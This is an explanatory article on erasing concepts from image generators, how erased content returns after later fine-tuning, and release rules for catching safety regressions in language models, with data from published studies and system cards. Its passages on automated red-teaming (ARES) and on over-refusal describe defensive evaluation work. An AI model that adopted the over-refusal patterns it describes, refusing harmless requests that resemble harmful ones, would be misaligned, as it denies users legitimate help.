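To erase a concept, the developer usually picks a harmless replacement, called an anchor, such as "person" for a celebrity or "art" for a painter's style. Some methods fine-tune the model until it treats the two prompts alike. Closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly, usually in seconds. If t is the embedding of the target, a that of the anchor, and R holds the embeddings of concepts to keep, they look for a change Δ to a matrix W that minimises:

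‖(W + Δ)t − Wa‖² + ‖ΔR‖²

The first term makes the target produce the anchor's output, and the second protects the concepts on the list.

Erasing concepts one after another can fail in two ways. A concept removed earlier may return, which is a regression on an earlier safety category. The model may also get worse at drawing harmless things, which is closer to over-refusal because a user with an innocent request doesn't get the image they asked for.

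Researchers usually score removal by prompting the model for the erased concept and checking whether a classifier recognises it in the image. A model that draws only noise would get a perfect score, so the removal score means little without a score for how well the model still draws harmless concepts.

### Removing concepts one at a time or all at once

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested removal requests that arrive one after another. They used a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, that reliably draws 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles. In one experiment they removed 12 styles in a random order, and in another, 12 objects. After each removal, they calculated three scores:

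- **Removed concepts.** The share of images in which the classifier does not find the removed concept that the prompt asks for. This covers every concept removed so far.
- **Related concepts.** The share of images in which the classifier correctly finds a retained concept of the same kind, such as another style.
- **Unrelated concepts.** The same share for the other kind, such as objects when the removed concepts are styles.

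The paper tests Concept Ablation, a widely used fine-tuning method, and Sculpting Memory, a newer one designed for removing several concepts. Both worked well for the first removal. With further removals, the score for removed concepts stayed high, but the scores for related and unrelated concepts collapsed. After 12 removals, Concept Ablation no longer produced meaningful images. The paper shows these scores in charts, without exact values.

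Lee and colleagues also tried returning to the original model at each request and removing all the concepts requested so far at once. This preserved harmless concepts much better, and it is similar to cumulative retraining with a restart.

Restarting training at every request takes more steps than removing concepts in sequence. In a shorter test, the researchers stopped each training run once it had removed 99% of the target content. Six removals in sequence took 2,100 training steps in total, the same as removing all six at once. A developer who restarted at every request would have needed 5,600 steps over the six runs.

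#### Drift from the original weights

The collapse probably happens because sequential removal moves the weights further and further from their starting values. After one removal, both approaches had moved the weights about equally far. The distance then kept growing with sequential removal but hardly changed with joint removal. The number of training steps does not explain the difference, since the sequential model had still moved much further when both had taken 2,100 steps. Lee and colleagues do not know why joint removal keeps the weights so close to the original.

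They use a standard approximation to connect distance with damage. If d is the distance from the original weights, the loss on retained concepts changes by at most about:

Gd + ½Hd²

G is the length of the gradient at the original weights, and H is the greatest curvature there. The original model already draws these concepts well, so G is small and the second term soon becomes the larger one. Suppose each of 12 removals moves the weights by one unit. The second term is then 144 times as large as after one removal if all the moves are in the same direction (d = 12), but only 12 times as large if they are at right angles to each other (d ≈ 3.5). The formula gives only an upper limit, so the weights can move a long way with less damage than this.

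#### What added regularisation achieved

Lee and colleagues added three restraints to the existing methods: penalising changes to the weights, updating only the weights most important for removing a concept, and merging separate models, each with one concept removed. All three reduced drift and improved retention, and merging worked best overall.

Merging saves work because the developer starts each removal from the original model and never has to repeat it. But averaging the models weakens each removal, and concepts disappear abruptly rather than gradually. When the researchers moved the weights in small steps from the original model to an erased one, the target concept stayed recognisable up to a certain point and then vanished. A merged model that falls just short of that point for one concept will still generate it.

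Concepts related to the removed ones remained the hardest to protect. After the researchers removed the style "Abstractionism", the model did worst on styles whose names had similar embeddings. They therefore projected each training step away from the embeddings of similar concepts, which gave the best scores for related styles and objects. They recommend combining projection with updating only the most important weights. In a test with six celebrities on a larger model, however, merging did better than projection, so the best method seems to depend on the model and the concepts.

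### Interference between successive edits

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, extended the sequence to 100 removals and worked out how closed-form edits add up. An edit that removes one concept has a simple structure. It measures how strongly a prompt's embedding c matches a pattern β_i, then adds that amount of a fixed direction α_i to the value. After N edits, the change for an unrelated prompt is:

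Σ (β_i · c) α_i

The squared length of this change is:

ΣΣ (β_i · c)(β_j · c)(α_i · α_j)

With 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms for the edits' separate effects and 9,900 for pairs of different edits. If each edit changes the value by 0.1 in the same direction, the total change is 10. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the pair terms are zero and the total change is 1.

Real edits tend to align with one another, for two reasons. Every removal in the sequence uses the same anchor, so a prompt related to "person" slightly activates all the celebrity edits. The edits also push the output in overlapping directions. Lee and colleagues similarly found that when different concepts shared an anchor, fine-tuning to remove them changed the weights in highly correlated ways.

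#### CEASE and its results

Wu and colleagues' remedy, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED, an existing closed-form method. The first is that no edit may change the output for the anchor, so Δa must be zero. The second is that when earlier edits have noticeably affected the new target, CEASE removes those edits' main output directions from the new edit. Removing one concept takes about 13 seconds.

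The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 100 celebrities were removed. An AI model identified the person in each image. The last column measures how much images from unrelated prompts differ from the original model's, and lower is better.

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | Change in unrelated pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
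| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 0% | 50.7 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 241.4 |
| Gradient projection | 0% | 0% | 303.9 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

CEASE kept most of the celebrities it was meant to preserve recognisable, while the methods that removed every target also lost every celebrity they were meant to preserve. Most of the benefit came from protecting the anchor, which alone gave a retention score of 65.2% and an FID of 48.6.

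With several of the other methods, a request for a removed celebrity produced noise instead of an ordinary person, which is a failure of quality, but the celebrity did not return. CEASE's average of 3.5% is harder to interpret because it could mean that many celebrities reappeared occasionally or that three or four reappeared almost every time. Wu and colleagues do not break the score down by when each celebrity was removed.

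The gradient projection in the table is the method Lee and colleagues found helpful over 12 removals. It might have done better here with different settings, but its collapse suggests that a method can work over a short sequence of removals and fail over a long one.

CEASE also did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder. The judge still recognised removed celebrities in 34.2% of CEASE's images, compared with 12.2% of SPEED's. SPEED also retained slightly more of the other celebrities (72.0% against 69.6%). CEASE changed unrelated pictures less, but it was not clearly better than SPEED on this model.

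Measuring interference directly, without generating images, is an unreliable way to detect damage. On unrelated prompts, UCE ended the sequence with slightly less measured interference than CEASE, even though UCE's images were far worse.

### Protecting the nearest concepts

Another approach is to keep training on some of the concepts that the model should retain. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) do this with a form of replay in *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*. Their method, DUGE, keeps a small set of captions, generates images for them with the original model, and trains each new version on the results. It also penalises changes from the previous version. They designed their tests with three and five successive removals of object classes.

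George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that general replay spends too much effort on concepts that were never in danger. Most of the damage falls on concepts close to the removed one. To find them, their method, LACU, gives the model the same noisy images with two different prompts, p and q, and compares its noise estimates ε:

d(p, q) = mean ‖ε(z, s, p) − ε(z, s, q)‖²

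Here z is a noisy image and s is the step in the drawing process. A small distance means the model treats the two prompts almost alike.

LACU uses this distance to choose both the replacements and the concepts to replay. For each prompt that contains the target, a language model suggests ten alternatives that keep the rest of the scene, and LACU picks the closest. "Apple on board" might become "peach on board", which requires a smaller change than mapping every apple prompt to one fixed anchor. LACU also replays the ten nearest concepts along with some random prompts, and trains the new version of the model to match the previous version on both.

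It selects a harmless replacement concept again before each removal. This matters if a concept that once served as a replacement later becomes a target, since a method with a fixed replacement could redirect that concept to itself.

George and colleagues removed ten concepts, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt and the style of Van Gogh, and averaged the results over five removal orders. Each table cell gives the score after one removal and after ten.

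| Method | Removed concept absent | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 99% → 96% | 55% → 9% | 77% → 8% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% → 90% | 73% → 34% | 84% → 34% |
| DUGE | 96% → 74% | 70% → 62% | 85% → 73% |
| Gradient projection | 99% → 83% | 68% → 61% | 85% → 71% |
| LACU | 99% → 90% | 84% → 72% | 89% → 87% |

LACU had the best balance, though it still lost 12 points on related concepts. A separate test of its parts supports the emphasis on nearby concepts. With a penalty on weight changes but no replay, the model kept only 39% of related concepts after ten removals. It kept 61% with replay but no penalty, and 74% with both. It also kept 61% when replacements and neighbours were chosen by the similarity of text embeddings instead of the model's noise estimates.

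The falling removal scores for DUGE and gradient projection are the clearest sign in these sequences that removed concepts might be returning. The score's definition does not specify whether it includes concepts from earlier steps, so the drop could also mean that the later removals were incomplete. Concept Ablation and ESD-x had higher removal scores but retained far less, the same trade-off between forgetting and intransigence that Chaudhry and colleagues described.

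### Whether harmless fine-tuning restores erased content

In most of these sequences, removed concepts stay removed but the model gets worse at generating harmless ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, can bring removed concepts back. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase content from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen images that did not include the erased concepts. Much of the erased content came back, an effect they call concept resurgence.

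They tested erasing celebrities, a fictional character, everyday objects and harmful content. The harmful content included self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, which they erased together. The table shows how often a classifier found the unwanted content before and after fine-tuning. It leaves out SDD, which damaged the model too badly for the harmful-content test.

| Method | Harmful content, before | Harmful content, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
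|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7% | 84.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 31.7% | 87.6% | 0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 40.3% | 84.8% | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 84.0% | 87.2% | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| MACE | 27.5% | 31.9% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 64.9% | 67.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

ESD, EraseDiff and SHS lost most of their protection against harmful content after fine-tuning. MACE did best, and its rise in harmful images was within the margin of error. UCE barely changed, but it had little protection to lose because about two-thirds of its images were harmful before fine-tuning.

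How well UCE works depends heavily on the type of concept. It gets near-perfect results on celebrities because an edit can redirect a celebrity's name, which is only a few words, to "person". Violence is harder to remove because it has no single name and a prompt can describe a violent scene in many ways.

After fine-tuning, some models also drew erased concepts that nobody had asked for. In one case, a model drew a car, an erased concept, when asked for an airplane. If harmful content returned in this way, a user could see it after an innocent request.

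To explain these results, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified linear model and show that some of the erased concept returns whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap at all with the directions that represent it. Real image generators are not linear, but the reasoning resembles that behind the gradient product for language models. The abrupt threshold that Lee and colleagues found also suggests that a model could drift most of the way back towards an erased concept before the concept appeared in any image.

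#### SPQR

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether fine-tuning a model on harmless images makes it more likely to produce nudity, violence, weapons, brutality or blood. Safety often broke down even though the models still drew good pictures and followed their prompts, so a developer who checked only quality would miss the regression. The more robust safety methods usually held up better when the fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

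The benchmark combines scores for safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness. If Δ is the rise in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning, robustness is:

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which stops a high score in one area from offsetting a very low score in another. The published formula gives a robustness of only 0.5 to a model that does not change at all, so such a model could score at most 0.8 overall. If Δ is in percentage points, as the safety formula implies, a rise of 2 points gives a robustness of 0.12 and a rise of 5 points gives 0.007. A developer would learn more from the change in each harm category than from the overall score.

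Alam and colleagues compared their automated safety judges' labels with those of three people on 250 images. On average across the five categories, the judges missed 11% of harmful images and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. The team did not use Q16, the classifier behind the harmful-content results in *Unstable Unlearning*, because other researchers had questioned its reliability. That paper's harmful-content percentages are therefore approximate, although the largest increases are probably too big to be classifier error alone.

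### How much of this evidence concerns harmful content

Only two of these six studies test harmful content: SPQR throughout, and Suriyakumar and colleagues in one of their four tasks. Both test whether protection survives later harmless training. The other four study successive removal, but of artistic styles, objects, fictional characters and real people. None of the six removes harm categories one after another, such as violence, then hate, then self-harm, and checks whether the earlier ones stay removed.

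The results for successive removal may therefore overstate how well these methods would work on harm categories. In the UCE results above, the same method removed almost every celebrity but left most of the harmful content. It is also less obvious which related concepts a model should keep when a harm category is removed. A developer who removes violence probably wants to keep boxing matches, surgery and paintings of battles, but none of the retention scores from the successive-removal tests measures how well a model can still generate them.

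### What carries over to language models

Small changes probably accumulate in language models too, since the mathematics of drift applies to any network that keeps training from its last version. The test of MART showed a similar pattern, with conversation scores falling a little in every round. The comparison by Lee and colleagues strengthens the case for restarting from an earlier model, or at least for comparing each update with the original as well as the previous version.

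The damage to nearby concepts is also similar to over-refusal in language models, which tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer could adapt the distance used in LACU by comparing a language model's next-word probabilities after two requests, then replay the harmless requests closest to the new category. This would need testing, because two requests can lead to similar refusals for different reasons.

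The high removal scores are much less relevant, because refusing a request is different from losing the ability to depict something. A language model has to recognise fraud to refuse to help with it, and needs information about how fraud works to advise a victim. An image generator can pass a removal test by treating a celebrity's name as if it were the word "person", or even by producing noise.

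Severe damage to an image generator's weights may stop it from showing the harmful concept along with everything else, but a language model whose refusals weaken may stay fluent and start answering harmful requests again. Erasures that last through 100 edits are therefore poor evidence that a language model's refusals would survive 100 updates.

Concept resurgence resembles what happens in language models, where harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. In both cases, the first round of training seems to suppress the unwanted behaviour without fully removing what the model needs to produce it. Developers of both kinds of model should therefore retest every old harm category after any later training, even training unrelated to safety.

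## Deciding whether the retrained model can be released

Any of the methods for language models described above can produce a version that handles the new category well but an old one worse than before. The developer's decision about whether to release it is easier to trust if the passing scores were set before training, because a team that has spent weeks on a model and can see which scores it misses will be tempted to change them.

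### A release rule and a model that fails it

Suppose a developer adds exam cheating to a model with nine old harm categories, and tests each version on 2,000 harmful requests per category. The release rule might have four parts:

1. The model must handle at least 90% of exam-cheating requests correctly, up from 20% now.
2. No old category may fall more than 2 points below the last release, or more than 3 points below the best earlier version.
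3. Self-harm, weapons and extremism may not fall more than 1 point below either version.
4. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless requests that resemble each category.

Severe harms have stricter limits because one harmful answer about weapons can do far more damage than one about an exam. Their scores also tend to start higher, so each point lost increases harmful answers by a larger proportion. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of harmful answers, while a fall from 80% to 78% raises it by a tenth.

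The invented scores below are the percentages of harmful requests that each version handles correctly.

| Category | Best earlier version | Last release | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 96 | 95 | 96 | Pass |
| Hate speech | 94 | 93 | 95 | Pass |
| Fraud | 95 | 95 | 94 | Pass |
| Self-harm | 98 | 98 | 98 | Pass |
| Sexual content | 95 | 94 | 95 | Pass |
| Drugs | 93 | 93 | 92 | Pass |
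| Weapons | 98 | 97 | 94 | **Fail** |
| Privacy | 94 | 92 | 93 | Pass |
| Extremism | 97 | 97 | 97 | Pass |
| Exam cheating | 20 | 20 | 93 | Pass |

The average over all ten categories rises from 87.4% to 94.7%, mostly because of exam cheating. The average over the nine old categories is 94.9% both before and after retraining. Neither average shows that harmful answers about weapons have doubled from 3% to 6%, too large a change to blame on chance with 2,000 requests per version. The candidate meets the over-refusal limit, since it refuses 4% of harmless exam questions and a smaller share of harmless requests in every other category, but it fails because of the weapons result.

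Separate limits sometimes block a model that is better overall, and one could argue that this candidate is an example. If users sent equal numbers of requests in every category, it would prevent 73 harmful answers about exams for every three it added about weapons. But to accept that trade, the developer would have to decide how many harmful exam answers are as bad as one harmful weapons answer, a decision that separate limits make unnecessary.

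### Small losses that add up

Suppose the safety score for fraud starts at 96% and each of the next five updates lowers it by 2 points. Every update passes a rule that allows a 2-point fall from the last release, but the score ends at 86%, and the rate of harmful answers about fraud rises from 4% to 14%. The 3-point limit on falls from the best earlier version would block the second update, which lowers the score to 92%. ReSI's gate has no such limit for WildJailbreak, and SESG's deployment bar allows a 5-point fall from the previous version in every round.

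Comparing a candidate only with the best earlier version can also block an improvement. If the fraud score has already fallen from 96% to 90%, rejecting a candidate that scores 92% because it is 4 points below the best would leave users with the current version, which scores lower. The developer could make an exception for candidates that improve on the last release, and keep fraud on the list of categories to repair. The best earlier score may also be a poor target if that version reached it by refusing nearly every question about money.

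### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains something close to a retention matrix, with scores for five successive flagship models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same set of difficult conversations. Each score is the percentage of answers that did not break policy. The table below compares Sol with its immediate predecessor and with the best of the four earlier models.

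| Category | Best earlier model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change from GPT-5.5 | Change from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.5 | 94.0 | 93.4 | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| Hate | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Self-harm | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | +2.8 | −4.2 |
| Gore | 87.7 | 80.0 | 70.8 | −9.2 | −16.9 |
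| Sexual content | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | +3.5 | +0.7 |

Only gore scored more than 2 points below GPT-5.5, but four categories scored more than 3 points below the best earlier model. The score for violent illicit behaviour dropped in three successive releases, from 97.5% to 97.1%, 94.0% and 93.4%. Some of the gaps from the best earlier model are probably noise, since the best of four scores tends to be too high.

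OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but all seven gore scores in the card are consistent with a test of 65 prompts. If that is right, GPT-5.5 failed 13 prompts and Sol failed 19, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.2, the best earlier model, failed eight, and chance is less likely to explain the gap between it and Sol. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models failed 26 and 27, which also suggests a real decline.

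OpenAI acknowledges that performance was similar except on gore, but does not explain why that score fell. The category covers graphic or gratuitous gore, not help with violent acts, and ChatGPT has extra protections for users identified as possibly under 18. A release rule with looser limits for less severe harms could have led to the same decision.

#### Losses alongside a newly added category

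A model's average score can stay steady even when its scores fall in most categories, as happened with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025. According to OpenAI, it scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking in ten of 13 categories. The largest falls were in harassment (81.5% to 74.7%), sexual content involving minors (95.3% to 90.1%) and hate (88.3% to 83.9%). But mental health, one of the two newly added categories, rose from 46.6% to 68.4%, so the average over all 13 barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.3%.

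OpenAI described the losses on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content as "light regressions" and said it was working on improvements. It did not explain what caused them or give prompt counts or margins of error for the scores. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the card has "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names.

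The gain on mental health may not have caused the losses, because successive models differ in many ways. GPT-5.1 Thinking, for example, also changed how long the model reasons about each problem. To isolate the effect of a new category, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the new examples and one without, and keep everything else the same.

Scores from different cards are even harder to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 Instant at 50.7% on emotional reliance. The November card lists the same version at 68.8%. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the regressions a release rule needs to catch.

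#### Over-refusal in a single category

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests, and says a lower score on hateful image prompts was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-6 Sol also improved on GPT-5.6's overall balance between safety and helpfulness. In biology, however, it refused 3.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its safety score on the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. Many developers would accept that trade, but a limit on the overall over-refusal rate would not have revealed it.

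GPT-6 Sol's safety score in ordinary cybersecurity chats fell from 98.3% to 95.7%. OpenAI calls this a modest regression and points out that refusals are only one of several safeguards. That defence is reasonable if the other safeguards catch the requests the model misses. A developer can check this by testing the whole system as well as the model alone.

#### Comparisons by Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.1 model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. This margin applies only to the overall score. Anthropic had also added policy areas to the test and replaced a few prompts since testing Opus 4.

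In its summary for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model generally performs as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias. Anthropic then describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, with over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. These comparisons are reassuring about each release, but safety can still decline slowly across a series of models that are each "comparable" to the last.

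Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

*Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new test category for illegal and controlled substances. The model's overall harmless-response rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6's. The overall rate alone cannot show whether the difference comes from the new category, an old one or the change in the tests.

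### Adding fresh tests

A fixed test mainly covers failures that the developer already knows about, so the developer also needs to test new attacks before deciding on release. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing and then ran new rounds with its latest attacker programs. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

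Tests on everyday conversations can also reveal problems that tests on difficult prompts miss. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used automated graders to count policy violations. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, although Sol had scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the difficult prompts in that category.

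OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so the increase could be due to chance. OpenAI judged the rate low enough to release the model. A developer using a simulation like this in a release rule should set an acceptable rate in advance, because almost any rate can look low afterward.

#### ARES: testing again after a repair

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a repaired model with newly generated prompts. The study used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and the reward model that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. ARES looks for failures in both models, because errors in the reward model can train the language model to behave harmfully.

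In ARES, an attacker model writes each test prompt by combining elements such as a topic and a goal, and also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A separate judge rates the main model's answer to the prompt, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. These ratings show whether the main model, the reward model or both failed. ARES repairs the reward model first, then uses it to retrain the main model. Both stages include general examples and harmless requests that look suspicious.

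In the first round, 63.5% of attempts exposed a weakness. In a second round, after the repair, only 4.3% did. The model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%, and its general abilities showed little or no decline.

The second round used new prompts but the same kind of attacker, so it mostly shows how well the repair works on familiar topics in new words. It would not reveal a problem with a harm category missing from the attacker's list. Liang and colleagues also limit the tests to single text requests and acknowledge that the tests may cover rare harms poorly. A developer should therefore have a second team draw up its own list of harms and methods and test the model before release.

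According to Liang and colleagues, many of the remaining failures involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. They warn that training a model to eliminate all the remaining failures would typically make it much too cautious. One of their experiments supports this concern, although they did not run another repair round to test it. When they left the harmless requests that look suspicious out of the training data, the safety score on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%.

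A developer trying to fix the last few failures should therefore keep the over-refusal limit and expect that some of those failures need a clearer policy instead of more training.

### What to do after a failed test

Before training again, the developer should check whether the reward model gives low scores to the failing answers. In ARES, repairing only the main model gave a safety score of 86% on HarmBench, while repairing the reward model as well gave 95%. The full repair also used more data, so the reward model repair may not account for the whole difference. But if the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers about weapons, further reinforcement learning could make the regression worse.

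**More replay** is the most direct repair. In the earlier budget of 10,000 examples, uniform sampling gave weapons 500. Raising that to 1,000 means taking 500 examples from elsewhere in the budget or making the training run longer. The developer also has to add harmless requests, such as questions from hunters and historians, and then retest every category. The new examples must not copy the test prompts that the candidate failed.

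Each new retraining attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the developer should test the final candidate on prompts not used in any earlier attempt.

**A smaller update** changes the old behaviour less, but also teaches the model less about exam cheating, where the candidate has only 3 points to spare. By the earlier approximation, moving the weights half as far halves both the progress on exam cheating and the damage from opposing gradients, and cuts the damage from curvature to a quarter. A smaller update is therefore a good choice if the original one overshot, but it does little to resolve a real conflict between the two categories.

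**A temporary guardrail model** lets the developer release the candidate sooner, but it can block many harmless requests. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day, of which 200 ask for harmful help with weapons. The candidate answers 12 of these, and the last release would have answered six. A guardrail that catches half of the 12 restores the old level, but if it also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, that is about 5,000 a day. Running it only on the 10,000 requests that mention weapons would cut this to about 50, but it would then miss harmful requests that don't mention weapons explicitly.

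The guardrail's usual accuracy may also be misleading, because a request that gets past the candidate is more likely to get past the guardrail too. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, and lets those users retry a request on a less capable model. A developer who calls a guardrail temporary should also set a date for removing or reviewing it.

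**Keeping the old version** avoids the weapons regression and needs no further training, but the old version still gives harmful answers to four in five exam-cheating requests. Sometimes the existing gap is too serious to leave unfixed. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, improved greatly on mental health and got slightly worse on extremism, and it would have been hard to justify holding it back for that reason.

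For the invented candidate, the best choice is probably to keep the last release, add a temporary guardrail for exam cheating, and retrain with more weapons examples. The guardrail will miss some requests, but a missed request for exam answers does much less harm than a missed request for help with a weapon.
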